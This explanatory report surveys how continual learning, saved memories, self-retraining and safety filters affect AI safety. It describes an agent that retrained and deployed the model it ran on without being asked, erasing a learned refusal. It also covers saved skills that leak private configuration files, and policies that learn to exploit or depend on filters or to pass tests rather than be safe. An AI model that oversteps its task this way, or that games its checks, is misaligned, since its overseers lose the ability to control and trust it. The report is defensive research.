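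*SEABench* (2026) compares agents that had modified themselves with unmodified agents on tasks designed to put safety under pressure. The modified agents failed 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32.2%), while the unmodified agents failed 833 times (24.3%). Self-modification increased failures by about a third, but most of the modified agents' failures would probably have happened without it.

#### Why do harmless memories cause harm?

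Zhao and colleagues studied agents with fixed weights that learned only from harmless tasks. All seven models they tested became less safe on all three benchmarks. On web tasks, for example, the attack success rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A longer prompt can by itself change a model's behavior, so one experiment replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 38% with these instructions and 51% with the memories. The content of the memories therefore caused nearly all of the increase. Retrieving more memories at once made the agent less safe, although each one was harmless.

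The researchers then reviewed the cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to complete a task, and none covered when to stop. In the household tasks, however, between 18% and 39% of the failures, depending on the model, occurred because the memories had helped the agent format its commands correctly, so it could now finish harmful tasks that it had previously bungled. That part of the increase is better described as improved skill than as weaker restraint.

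#### Saved skills that carry harm forward

A memory can also contain the harmful step itself. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the standard procedure. Much later, another user asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent follows the saved procedure and leaks the files.

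Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on sequences of related tasks. Each sequence had nine malicious tasks and nine harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. They wiped everything between tasks except the library of saved skills, so any harm that carried over had to come from the library. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm in the new session. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, far more than most real users would supply, and all the agents ran on the same underlying model.

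### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

In those experiments, researchers gave the system a way to learn. The security company Irregular instead studied whether an agent would start retraining a model without being told to. In its *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), one model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain-language requests into a query language that Irregular had made up, and at first it got every test question wrong.

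Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to fix the system. The agent decided that the shared model was the cause, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version for both the application and future copies of itself. The instructions had not mentioned training or replacing the model.

The agent made the decision itself, but Irregular had given it access to the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy a new version. Agents proposed retraining more often when they had such access, and less often when the application offered an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even without a hint in the task or the code, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

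In one of Irregular's demonstrations, the model absorbed sensitive information during such an update and could then repeat it without access to the source. In another, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service that used the shared model. The demonstrations show that a repair job can erase a trained constraint, but not how often this would happen.

Irregular's agent was doing routine maintenance, whereas in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers asked language models to edit their own weights. An operator who permits training and deployment as separate actions may not have considered that an agent could combine them.

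### Does safety training have to come last?

Subramani and Arike's 2026 series on continual learning offers a general explanation for many of these failures. At present, developers apply and test their safety measures after nearly all other training, so no later training undoes them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the series, calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it, because learning during deployment becomes another phase of training, aimed at success at the job. The post compares the effect to that of working in a job that rewards billable hours, which may make people less honest about how they spend their time.

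Learning after deployment makes tests before release less informative. It also reduces the benefit of leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data, because an agent can pick it up later. A filter on what the agent learns could help, but a malicious user could supply the material one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

According to the post, these risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and unreadable. An update is unbounded if repeated learning can take the system arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested. Weight changes are often both unbounded and unreadable, though researchers may learn to interpret some of them. Notes in plain text are easier to limit, inspect and remove. The post also argues that text may be more dangerous in one respect, because an agent whose whole personality is stored in a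 few files can copy itself without stealing any weights.

### Are readable memories safer than weight updates?

An operator who deletes all of an agent's memories restores the tested model but loses everything useful the agent learned. The more practical question is whether someone can find and remove only the harmful part.

Checking the skills an agent saves seems to mostly keep them safe. Mao and colleagues added a checker that reads each new skill, marks unsafe passages and deletes or narrows them without adding any text. It also tracks the results of using each skill and retires those that lead to harm. In tests on one agent, the share of new-session tasks that ended in harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The agent also completed somewhat fewer harmless tasks in the new session, but a more careful version of the checker largely avoided this drop.

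Reading the memories helps much less with the problem Zhao and colleagues found, because no single memory in their experiments was harmful. The delivery robot might save the note "the landing is the quickest way to the post room". The note is true, and a reviewer would approve it. It becomes dangerous only on a wet day, or together with a dozen other notes about saving time. A reviewer would have to test how the robot behaves with the whole collection, just as they would test how it behaves after a weight update.

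Text alone can also cause large changes. It lowered the coding agent's refusal rate by 45 points, compared with a drop of about 25 points for the models that trained themselves for 500 steps. The models and tests were different, so the comparison can't show which channel is worse. Memory may also change behaviour more suddenly. The customer-service agent could have passed a test at round 50 and failed badly ten rounds later, while the self-trained models declined gradually.

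A system's updates can also have limited side effects even if nobody can read what they store. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares shared added weights, which affect every input, with a table in which short sequences of tokens look up their own entries. These entries are learned numbers that people cannot read. The study measured how far each system's internal representations of ordinary maths text moved as the system learned one task after another. This drift rose from 45% to 97% with the shared weights, while with the table it reached 25% after the first task and stayed there. The study measured general drift rather than safety.

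A fair test would give the same agent the same experience, once as text and once as a weight update, and compare its safety afterwards. The nearest experiment, in *Membrane* (2026), did this with guard models, which learned about attacks through either written memories or fine-tuning. Which method performed better depended on the test. A written memory affects only the requests that retrieve it, whereas fine-tuning on a small set of attacks can change how the guard judges all other requests.

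Text memory appeals to companies partly because it seems to need less checking. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists a new round of safety tests among the drawbacks of every weight update, and proposes keeping the weights fixed and using an external memory instead. An operator who skips those tests because the weights haven't changed is taking a risk, given the results from Zhao and colleagues. The memories in *Learning on the Job* also transferred from one model to another, so replacing a model wouldn't necessarily remove a problem stored in its memory.

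### Can continual learning make a system safer?

The same mechanisms can strengthen safe behaviour if the system learns from the right experience. Subramani and Arike point out that a developer could correct a failure soon after it appears in use, and that this might work better than the usual remedy of rewriting the model's instructions. Readable memories would also give monitors more to inspect. Subramani and Arike leave open whether methods that teach new skills well will teach safe behaviour equally well.

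There is some direct evidence that agents can become safer by learning from their own failures. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trained agents this way, using six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. After two rounds, all six had improved on separate tests of harmful requests and of tool use under attack. The tests also measured whether the agents still completed legitimate tasks, so an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything. However, the researchers chose the failures and the training goal with safety in mind, and learning from ordinary use doesn't involve that selection. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the improvement would last through months of other learning.

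Memory can have a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents harmful tasks as well as harmless ones, memories of refusing largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the agents also had memories of carrying out harmful tasks. However, the agents also started to refuse some harmless tasks, so they completed fewer of them.

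## What does a policy learn while a filter corrects it?

A filter that always stops the delivery robot at the stairs also changes the data the robot learns from. The robot never falls, so it never learns from experience that driving onto the stairs is a mistake. How the training algorithm records a corrected step determines what the robot learns instead.

### Which action gets the reward?

Suppose the robot reaches the third-floor landing, where it can turn or go forward. Turning is safe and earns a reward of 1. If the policy proposes "forward", a post-shield makes the robot turn instead, which also earns 1. The algorithm can credit this reward to the executed action or to the proposed one, and it can subtract a penalty for the override.

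| How the algorithm records an override | Score for "turn" | Score for "forward" | If the filter is later removed or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward goes to the executed action | 1 | Stays at its starting value | The robot may turn or fall, depending on that value |
| Reward goes to the proposed action | 1 | 1 | The robot falls on about half its visits if it breaks ties at random |
| Reward goes to the proposed action, minus 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | The robot turns |

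When the executed action gets the credit, the policy learns nothing about "forward". If the score for "forward" started at 0, the robot turns anyway. If it started at 2, the policy proposes "forward" on every visit, the filter overrides it, and nothing corrects the score. A high starting score is plausible in a neural network, because "forward" earns rewards in corridors and a landing may look much like a corridor.

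Crediting the proposed action makes the policy indifferent between actions, so a small difference in scores can decide which one it proposes. If training elsewhere in the building raises the score for "forward" by 0.01, a robot that always picks the highest-scoring action will propose "forward" on every visit.

The penalty lets the robot learn to avoid the stairs without falling down them, but it has to be larger than the reward the robot gains from being corrected. If the robot's own clumsy turn earns 0.4, the filter's smooth turn earns 1, and the penalty is 0.5, then an override is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The robot does better by heading for the stairs and letting the filter turn it. A penalty above 0.6 would remove that incentive. A similar incentive led Cursor's coding agent to make invalid tool calls.

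Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training with either way of crediting the proposed action. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. Penalties also hurt performance in one of their grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent. Only a shielded agent without penalties found the best route.

Learning algorithms also differ in whether they take overrides into account. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what common algorithms learn in the long run when something changes their actions. Some ignore the changes. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action from what happens when the agent executes it, so it learns the policy that would be best without any overrides. Others learn, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that lower their reward.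 Evolutionary search does this because it selects policies only by the total reward they earn with the overrides included.

Which kind of algorithm is safer depends on how the policy can avoid being overridden. If overrides slow the robot down, an algorithm that takes them into account may teach it to keep away from the stairs, but may also teach it to exploit a gap in the filter's coverage. An algorithm that ignores overrides creates no incentive to exploit such a gap, but also none to stop proposing the blocked action.

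### What happens when a mask is removed?

With an action mask, there is never an unsafe proposal to punish. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show the effect on learning with four actions that start with equal scores. If the policy picks the first action and earns a reward, an ordinary update changes the four scores in proportion to:

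0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25

If a mask forbids the third action, the changes are instead:

0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33

The score of the forbidden action doesn't change directly, but in a network with shared weights, updates made in other situations can still change it.

Huang and Ontañón then trained agents with a mask and tested them without it. The agents had to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, and the mask kept them from selecting squares that held no usable unit. With the mask, they earned a return of 40 on every map.

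| Map size | Return with the mask | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 |

Without the mask, the agents on the 16 × 16 map made about 165 invalid selections per game, in games of at most 200 steps. They still did far better than agents trained with only a penalty for invalid actions, which earned a reward of 1 or less on all but the smallest map. But an invalid selection in this game only wastes a turn. A robot that kept most of its useful behaviour without its filter could still fall the first time it reached a staircase.

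A newer experiment shows that a policy trained with a mask can give a forbidden action a higher probability than an untrained policy would. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. One of them, "descend", works only on a ladder and only after the player has killed eight monsters. An untrained policy gives each action a probability of 1/43, or about 0.023. Early in training with a mask, the policy gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 when the mask forbade it.

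The policy had learned to favor descending everywhere, including places where the action was invalid. Training did not require it to distinguish valid places from invalid ones, because the mask already blocked the action where it was invalid. The network's internal representations of the two kinds of place had a correlation of about 0.75 to 0.85.

Training without a mask caused the opposite error. "Descend" usually achieved nothing, so the agents learned to avoid it everywhere, including on ladders, where its probability fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. For a simplified network with fixed features, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the probability of such an action, before the agent first reaches a place where it works, is at most

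e^(−*K*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of actions and *K* is the total downward push that the action's score has received from training elsewhere. With 43 actions and *K* = 5, the limit is about 0.00016. A penalty could likewise teach the delivery robot to avoid "forward" in any corridor that resembles a landing.

The proposed remedy is to keep the mask during training and also train the network to predict which actions are valid. The best agent trained this way earned a return of 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 when its own predictions replaced the mask. Agents trained with only the mask scored −0.9 when their predictions replaced it, but they had never been trained to predict valid actions, so this score doesn't measure the effect of simply removing a mask. The mask mostly blocked useless moves, but it also stopped the player from walking into lava.

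In a system that keeps learning, later training could erase the predictor along with other trained behaviour, because the predictor shares its weights with the policy.

### Training with a filter and testing without it

The most direct evidence on dependence on the filter comes from simulated spacecraft. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with different filters, penalties and learning algorithms. "Run time assurance" is their term for a filter that checks and changes actions while the system operates. They used ten random seeds for each configuration and ran the finished policies with the filter on and off.

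In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that is about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and tightens as the craft gets closer. The next table shows how often agents trained with PPO docked successfully. Their filter handed control to a backup controller whenever a simulation predicted that the backup could no longer recover.

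| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Docked with the filter on | Docked with the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents sometimes became dependent on the filter. The penalty made this less likely but did not rule it out. Results varied a lot between random seeds. On a much easier task, balancing a pendulum, agents trained in the same two ways did equally well with and without the filter.

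Docking successfully is also not the same as docking safely. Hamilton and colleagues report speed violations for a similar filter that switches at a boundary computed in advance. Dividing their average counts by the average length of a run gives these shares for PPO in two dimensions:

| Training | Docked with the filter off | Steps overridden with the filter on | Steps in violation with the filter off |
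|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 47% | 60% | 51% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 68% | 0.14% | 0.15% |
| Filter, no penalty | 83% | 69% | 67% |
| Filter, penalty for overrides | 89% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Filter, reward credited to the executed action | 0% | 100% | 99.9% |

Agents trained with a filter and no penalty docked almost as well once the filter was removed, but they broke the speed limit on two-thirds of their steps. The penalty affected safety far more than the filter did, and agents trained with a penalty alone were just as safe as those trained with both. However, they had to break the limit during training to learn to obey it, which may be unacceptable with real hardware.

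The agents in the last row failed because PPO assumes that the current policy chose the recorded actions, and here the filter chose many of them. An algorithm that can learn from another controller's actions, such as SAC, may cope better. SAC agents trained this way balanced the pendulum for the full 200 steps once the filter was removed, while PPO agents lasted about 65 steps on average. But SAC almost never learned to dock under any arrangement, so the comparison covers only the pendulum, which is the easier task.

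The benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* supports penalising the policy when the filter overrides it. It compared masking, projection and random replacement on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. Replacement earned the most reward on average and needed the fewest interventions. For both replacement and projection, adding the penalty led to the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate.

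Projection did worse, possibly because it moves every unsafe command to the edge of the safe range. The policy then gets a lot of experience at that edge and less with safe commands further inside the range. The filters stayed on throughout the benchmark, so its results can't show what the policies would have done without them.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) also examined run-time filters, with policies that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. With the filter's overrides and penalty disabled, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a pole balanced on a cart. Control became less precise on the cart and on a quadrotor. Because the comparison disabled the overrides and the penalty together, it doesn't show which the policies had relied on.

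All these experiments used games or simulated machines. They don't show how much a language model might come to depend on an output classifier, or what happens if training continues for months with the filter on.

### Does a filter hide forgetting?

Anisimov and colleagues warn that a shield may hide forgetting, but they also accept that it can keep the executed actions safe after any amount of further training. Both claims can be true because the whole system can act safely even when the policy might not do so by itself.

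If the filter never fails and the policy never runs without it, only the combined behaviour of policy and filter matters. The policy could propose driving down the stairs a hundred times a day without hurting anyone. Otherwise, safety also depends on the policy's trained habit of avoiding the stairs. Suppose the robot visits the landing 1,000 times a day, the policy proposes "forward" on 0.1% of visits, and the filter independently fails once in 10,000 checks. The robot then falls about once in 10,000 days. If the policy loses this habit and proposes "forward" on half its visits, the robot falls about once every 20 days, even though the filter is as reliable as before.

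It could take several months to distinguish a small rise in accidents from bad luck. The loss would show up much sooner if someone copied the policy to a robot without the filter, or if the filter's model went out of date and the filter stopped blocking some dangerous moves.

A filter can also contribute to the forgetting that it hides. A policy that learned safe habits before release may keep learning behind a filter and receive full reward each time its proposal is corrected. Nothing in the new data then favours safe proposals over unsafe ones. Because the filter prevents the accidents that would have reinforced the safe habits, updates for other purposes can weaken them. A penalty for overrides would restore some of the incentive to propose safe actions.

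### Retraining the policy after an intervention

A filter's interventions can also serve as training data. In an ordinary Simplex design, the verified base controller may stay in control for good once it has taken over from the policy. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) extends this design so that, while the base controller is in charge, the system retrains the policy on what went wrong. It returns control to the policy once this is safe.

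Hamilton and colleagues describe how a training algorithm can record an intervention in this design, though they did not test it. It stores two examples:

- The backup action, with the reward and the next observation that followed it.
- The rejected action, with the reward and the next observation that a simulation predicts for it.

For the robot on the landing, the first example gives "turn" a score of 1. If the simulation predicts a fall worth −10, the second example gives "forward" a score of −10. The policy learns about the fall without the robot falling. The score also depends on the predicted harm, whereas a fixed penalty of 0.5 would be the same for a fall and a scratched wall.

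If the simulation's model of the building is wrong, the policy learns the same mistake the filter makes. Hamilton and colleagues also note that the method only works with algorithms that can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, which excludes PPO.

Retraining can cause forgetting. A policy that learns mostly from its recent mistakes on one landing may get worse at another. The switch still protects the robot because it intervenes again after a bad proposal, but control could pass back and forth many times if each round of retraining undid the last. Mixing in examples from other places would reduce that risk.

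### Can overrides warn of lost safety?

Each override means that the policy proposed an action the filter classified as unsafe. If the filter and the robot's surroundings stay the same, a rise in the share of proposals overridden suggests that the policy has lost some of its trained safety. Suppose the filter overrides the robot on 5 of 1,000 visits to the landing in its first month and on 80 of 1,000 a year later. The robot did not fall in either month, but its trained habit of acting safely there has weakened.

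The docking results support this use. For the PPO agents in the second docking table, the share of steps overridden with the filter on was within about nine percentage points of the share of violations with it off. The size of the corrections is also informative. Among agents trained with a filter, the average correction was 0.94 for those without a penalty and 0.06 for those with one.

The override rate can still understate how often a policy would break the limit without the filter. The same filter overrode 16% of steps by SAC agents trained with it and no penalty, but these agents broke the limit on 62% of steps when run without it. One override probably slowed the craft enough that it needed no correction for some time, whereas without the filter it kept speeding.

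The pendulum gave the opposite result. The filter overrode SAC agents trained without a penalty 37 times in 1,000 test runs, but the reported averages imply only one failure in 1,000 runs without the filter, so many of the overrides did not prevent a failure.

The rate can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with forgetting:

- If deliveries to the third floor stop, overrides stop too, even if the robot has forgotten about stairs entirely. Counting overrides per visit to a dangerous place helps, but a place that the robot no longer visits gives no information.
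- If engineers make the filter stricter, overrides rise although the policy is the same.
- If the filter's model is out of date, a low rate may mean that the filter is missing dangerous proposals.
- If training penalises overrides, the policy can reduce them by doing less. A robot that refuses to leave the post room never triggers the filter.

A mask leaves no overrides to count, but the operator can record how much probability the policy gives to forbidden actions before the mask removes them, as Zabounidis and colleagues did for "descend". For masking, the benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a measure based on the size of the set of permitted actions, which shows how restrictive the mask is but not whether the policy would have chosen a forbidden action.

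A sudden rise in overrides is therefore a good reason to test the policy in a simulator with the filter off. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. The tests should include places the robot has not visited recently, since a loss there would not appear in its override record.

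## Can an update be checked or limited before it takes effect?

An update constraint determines which new weights may take effect, so it acts before a less safe policy is in use. A rise in overrides reveals such a policy only afterward. One kind of constraint keeps training within a certified region, a set of weight values for which engineers have proved that every policy is safe. Other kinds are procedural, such as testing each version before release or agreeing with a regulator in advance on which changes are allowed.

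### Building a certified region

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed the general method for neural networks, and Anisimov and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning in SafeAdapt. For the delivery robot, it would work like this:

1. Start with a policy that is already safe.
2. List every safety-critical state and the safe actions in it. On the landing, facing the stairs, "turn" and "stop" are safe and "forward" is unsafe.
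3. Draw a box around the policy's weights by letting each weight move up or down by a certain amount. Calculate bounds on the network's outputs that hold for all weights in the box.
4. Enlarge the box as long as the bounds show that every policy inside it is safe.
5. Train on the new task. After each update, move any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

The third step uses interval bound propagation. Suppose the policy's score for "turn" on the landing is *a* and its score for "forward" is 0.5*b*, with weights *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. If both weights may move by up to *h*, "turn" scores at least 2 − *h* and "forward" scores at most 0.5 + 0.5*h*. "Turn" always scores higher if 2 − *h* > 0.5 + 0.5*h*, so any *h* below 1 is safe. In a larger network, the method carries these lower and upper limits from layer to layer. This takes at most about four times as much computation as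 running the network once.

The bounds are always valid, but they can be loose because they ignore how quantities depend on each other. Suppose an early layer outputs a number *z* between 1 and 3, and the final scores are 2*z* for "turn" and *z* for "forward", so "turn" always scores higher. The bounds only show that "turn" scores at least 2 and "forward" at most 3, which doesn't rule out "forward" scoring higher. The bounds get looser with every layer, and the weights in the early layers contribute most to this. In a deep network, the box may therefore leave the early layers almost no room to change.

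The algorithm enlarges the box with the Lagrangian method, maximizing the size of the box instead of the reward and enforcing the safety bound instead of the cost limit. The largest box isn't always the most useful. In one test by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the box was still growing after 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that left the most room for the next task had appeared early. The later growth seemed to be mostly in weights that hardly affect the output. The researchers therefore save several boxes along the way and pick one at each update.

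### SafeAdapt's threshold

The search for a box needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the weights. SafeAdapt uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. Even when this total is above one half, the most probable action can be unsafe. If the policy gives "turn" a probability of 0.38, "stop" 0.23 and "forward" 0.39, the two safe actions, "turn" and "stop", add up to 0.61, but a robot that picks the most probable action goes forward and drives down the stairs.

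SafeAdapt therefore requires the safe total in every critical state to be greater than

*M* / (1 + *M*)

where *M* is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. If the total is above 2/3, the more probable of the two safe actions has a probability above 1/3, while "forward" has less than 1/3. The robot then never picks "forward". The same argument works for any *M*, because the best safe action always has a probability above 1/(1 + *M*) and all the unsafe actions together have less than that.

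The threshold also excludes some safe policies. With probabilities of 0.45 for "turn", 0.15 for "stop" and 0.40 for "forward", the robot turns, which is safe, but the safe actions total only 0.60, which is below the threshold. The threshold rises with the number of safe actions and is 0.9 when there are nine.

### Clipping compared with EWC

In the one-weight example, an EWC penalty of strength 4 kept *w* within its safe limit of 0.5 only until the new task's pull exceeded 4/3. SafeAdapt clips the weight instead:

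*w*_new = min(0.5, max(−0.5, *w*_proposed))

The weight stops at 0.5 however strong the pull is. It stays there even after a thousand more updates on the same task, because the box remains centred on the original weight.

Clipping also restricts weak tasks less than EWC does. A task with a pull of 0.1 moves the weight only to about 0.05 under EWC, but to 0.5 under clipping. But under clipping, the policy can't learn anything that requires a weight outside the box. If the robot needs *w* = 1 to do its new job, no amount of extra training will enable it to do that job.

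### The Frozen Lake experiments

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole in the ice. They trained agents on one arrangement of holes, retrained them on another, and then tested them on the original arrangement. The table shows averages over ten random seeds on a 4 × 4 grid.

| Method | Critical states with a safe choice (old task) | Safe episodes (old task) | Reached the goal (old task) | Reached the goal (new task) |
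|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

After ordinary retraining, the agents still chose safely in 88% of critical states, but nine out of ten fell into a hole, because a single wrong choice on an agent's route is enough to make it fall. A developer who looked only at the percentage of states with safe choices would have greatly underestimated the damage.

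The paper lists only one value for the strength of the EWC penalty. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safety, though still without a guarantee.

Anisimov and colleagues also tried a different layout in three sizes. Ordinary retraining and EWC always mastered the new task here, so the last column shows how much SafeAdapt's limit reduced learning of that task.

| Grid | Safe episodes, ordinary retraining | Safe episodes, EWC | Safe episodes, SafeAdapt | New-task success, SafeAdapt |
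|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 × 6 | 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |

The drop to 88% probably comes from a single agent. The percentages for the largest grid correspond to one out of eight runs and seven out of eight, so two of the ten runs may be missing. This is too little data to show how quickly the room to learn shrinks as the grid gets bigger.

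In a second game, agents collected good apples and avoided poisoned ones. With every method, all episodes on the old task stayed safe, although ordinary retraining and EWC left some unsafe choices in states that the agents didn't visit. SafeAdapt's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary retraining. The region prevents unsafe choices on the old task, but it doesn't preserve the agent's skill at it.

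### When does the guarantee hold?

SafeAdapt's proof covers only the dangers on the list. If builders open a second staircase, every policy in the region still avoids the first one, but a robot following any of them might drive down the second. In the experiments, nothing protected the agents from the new holes while they learned where the holes were. A certified region can therefore prevent the loss of an old constraint, but like a shield, it can go out of date.

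The guarantee holds for each version of the policy only if the robot always picks its most probable action. If it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, it could drive forward on almost a third of its visits to the landing and still meet the threshold of 2/3. PPO, the algorithm in these experiments, learns by trying actions at random in this way, so the guarantee doesn't cover the exploration that produces the next version of the policy. The robot would have to explore in a simulator or behind a shield.

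Listing every critical state is easy for a grid with 16 squares but impossible for a robot that sees the stairs through a camera, because there are too many possible images. Engineers could divide the building into squares and give the policy its position instead, but the guarantee would then depend on the position being correct. In Frozen Lake, the agent's input also includes a label for the current task. The proof covers only inputs with the old task's label, so a robot that returned to the third floor with the wrong label would have no guarantee.

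The labels on actions also have to be correct. SafeAdapt's definition covers only one step ahead, so it misses the danger when a robot is already moving too fast to stop. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, which checks further ahead. The shield would then provide the rule, and the region would keep the policy following that rule even when the shield was off.

Finally, the proof doesn't guarantee that any policy in the region can do the new task, and the set of allowed weights tends to shrink as tasks accumulate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a region for each task and allow only weights that lie in all of them. Suppose *w* is 0.5 after the second task, and the region for that task runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The overlap with the earlier region leaves only values between 0.2 and 0.5 for the third task, less than a third of the original range.

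Storing examples from old tasks can restore some of that room, because the algorithm can then compute a new region around the latest weights. In a test on handwritten digits, this version with 15,000 stored examples did better than A-GEM in the hardest setting. But a system that keeps its old data could also replay it, so the region's main advantage over replay is the proof.

### What has been certified in larger models?

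In their experiments with larger models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only the last part of each model. For one test, they took text-embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers, from five companies. They left these models unchanged and trained a single layer on top to recognise hate speech. They then computed a certified region for that layer and trained it further on five other collections of hateful and harmless posts. A similar test started with English reviews and moved on to other languages.

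The regions guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original data in these tests, and the classifiers still learned from the new data, though sometimes slightly less well. It is hard to tell how much the limit reduced learning. For hate speech, the paper compares all five embedding models with a baseline that uses only one of them, so a better embedding model could hide the reduction.

None of this certifies that a language model will keep refusing harmful requests. That would require bounds through dozens of layers and a list of the requests to refuse. The method is closer to being usable in a guard model, since a hate-speech classifier is a simple guard. A developer could teach the guard to recognise harmful code comments while guaranteeing a minimum accuracy on ordinary prose.

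That guarantee would be about an average, and it would depend on a sample of texts. The developer has to leave a margin for sampling error, which for an error rate is

√(ln(1/*β*) / (2*N*))

where *N* is the number of test examples and *β* is the accepted chance of being wrong. Suppose the guard may miss at most 10% of harmful prose. With 1,000 examples and *β* = 1%, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so no guard in the region may miss more than 5.2% of the sample. A guard that already misses 5% then has almost no room to change. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to 1.5 points.

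The margin is valid only if the examples were not used to train the guard or choose the region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out examples, but their outline of the algorithm uses the same data for training and for computing the region.

It also helps to know what the system will have to learn. In one test with handwritten digits, an ordinary region limited accuracy on the second task to 20%. Using a few examples from that task to decide which weights should stay free raised accuracy to 73%. Without such examples, the best result was 39%, and results varied a lot between runs. A developer may be able to supply examples for a planned change, such as support for a new language, but not for whatever the system will have to learn from its users.

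The extra computation was modest for a small network. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

### Tests before release and rollback

Testing before release checks one version of the policy at a time, whereas a certified region covers versions that nobody has tested. But testing can be used with any model, and it is the update constraint companies rely on in practice. How well it works depends on what the developer compares each version with.

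Suppose a developer rejects any version whose refusal rate is more than 1 percentage point below that of the version before it. Twenty updates that each lower the rate by 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would lower it by 18 points. At one update every five hours, as with Cursor's coding model, this would take just over four days. If the developer instead compared each version with the original release, the second update would be blocked.

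Trying many versions also makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and a developer tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the results are independent. A second test with fresh examples reduces this chance to about 5%.

Even a well-designed test misses problems it doesn't measure, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o missed flattery. Testing also has to cover every way new weights can reach users. In Irregular's experiment, the agent itself deployed the retrained model.

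If a bad update gets through, the developer can go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This requires the old weights and a way to tell which version was the last safe one. If the fault appeared in a single update and stayed, testers can find that update by repeatedly halving the range of versions it could be in, which takes five rounds of tests for 32 saved versions. If safety declined gradually, no single update marks the change, and the developer has to decide how much of the decline to undo.

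Restoring earlier weights doesn't restore an agent's notes or tools, so the developer needs to save those as well. A rollback also removes anything useful the system has learned since the restored version was saved, which gives a company a reason to delay it when the evidence of harm is unclear.

### Limits on drift

Besides its proposed limit on drift, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests detailed logs of what a system has learned, continuous monitoring by regulators, and separate components for safe behaviour and for learning, though it considers none of these fully developed.

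The main difficulty in limiting drift is choosing what to measure. The total distance between the old and new weights is simple to calculate but is a poor guide to safety. In the one-weight example, a change of 0.6 in *w* makes the policy unsafe, while a weight unrelated to safety could change by 100 without harm. A certified region is a better drift limit because it sets a separate limit for each weight.

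Developers can also compare a model's outputs before and after an update, for instance with the KL divergence, but the result depends on the prompts. A language model could give almost the same answers to maths questions after it had stopped refusing harmful requests. A useful measure would have to include many kinds of harmful requests, which makes it much like an ordinary safety test.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that if a system learns from everything it sees, frequent testing could teach it to pass tests rather than to be safe. Keeping test conversations out of the training data would reduce this risk. The Initiative also hopes researchers will be able to check after each batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but tools for following such mechanisms through training don't exist yet.

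### Approval of planned changes in the United States

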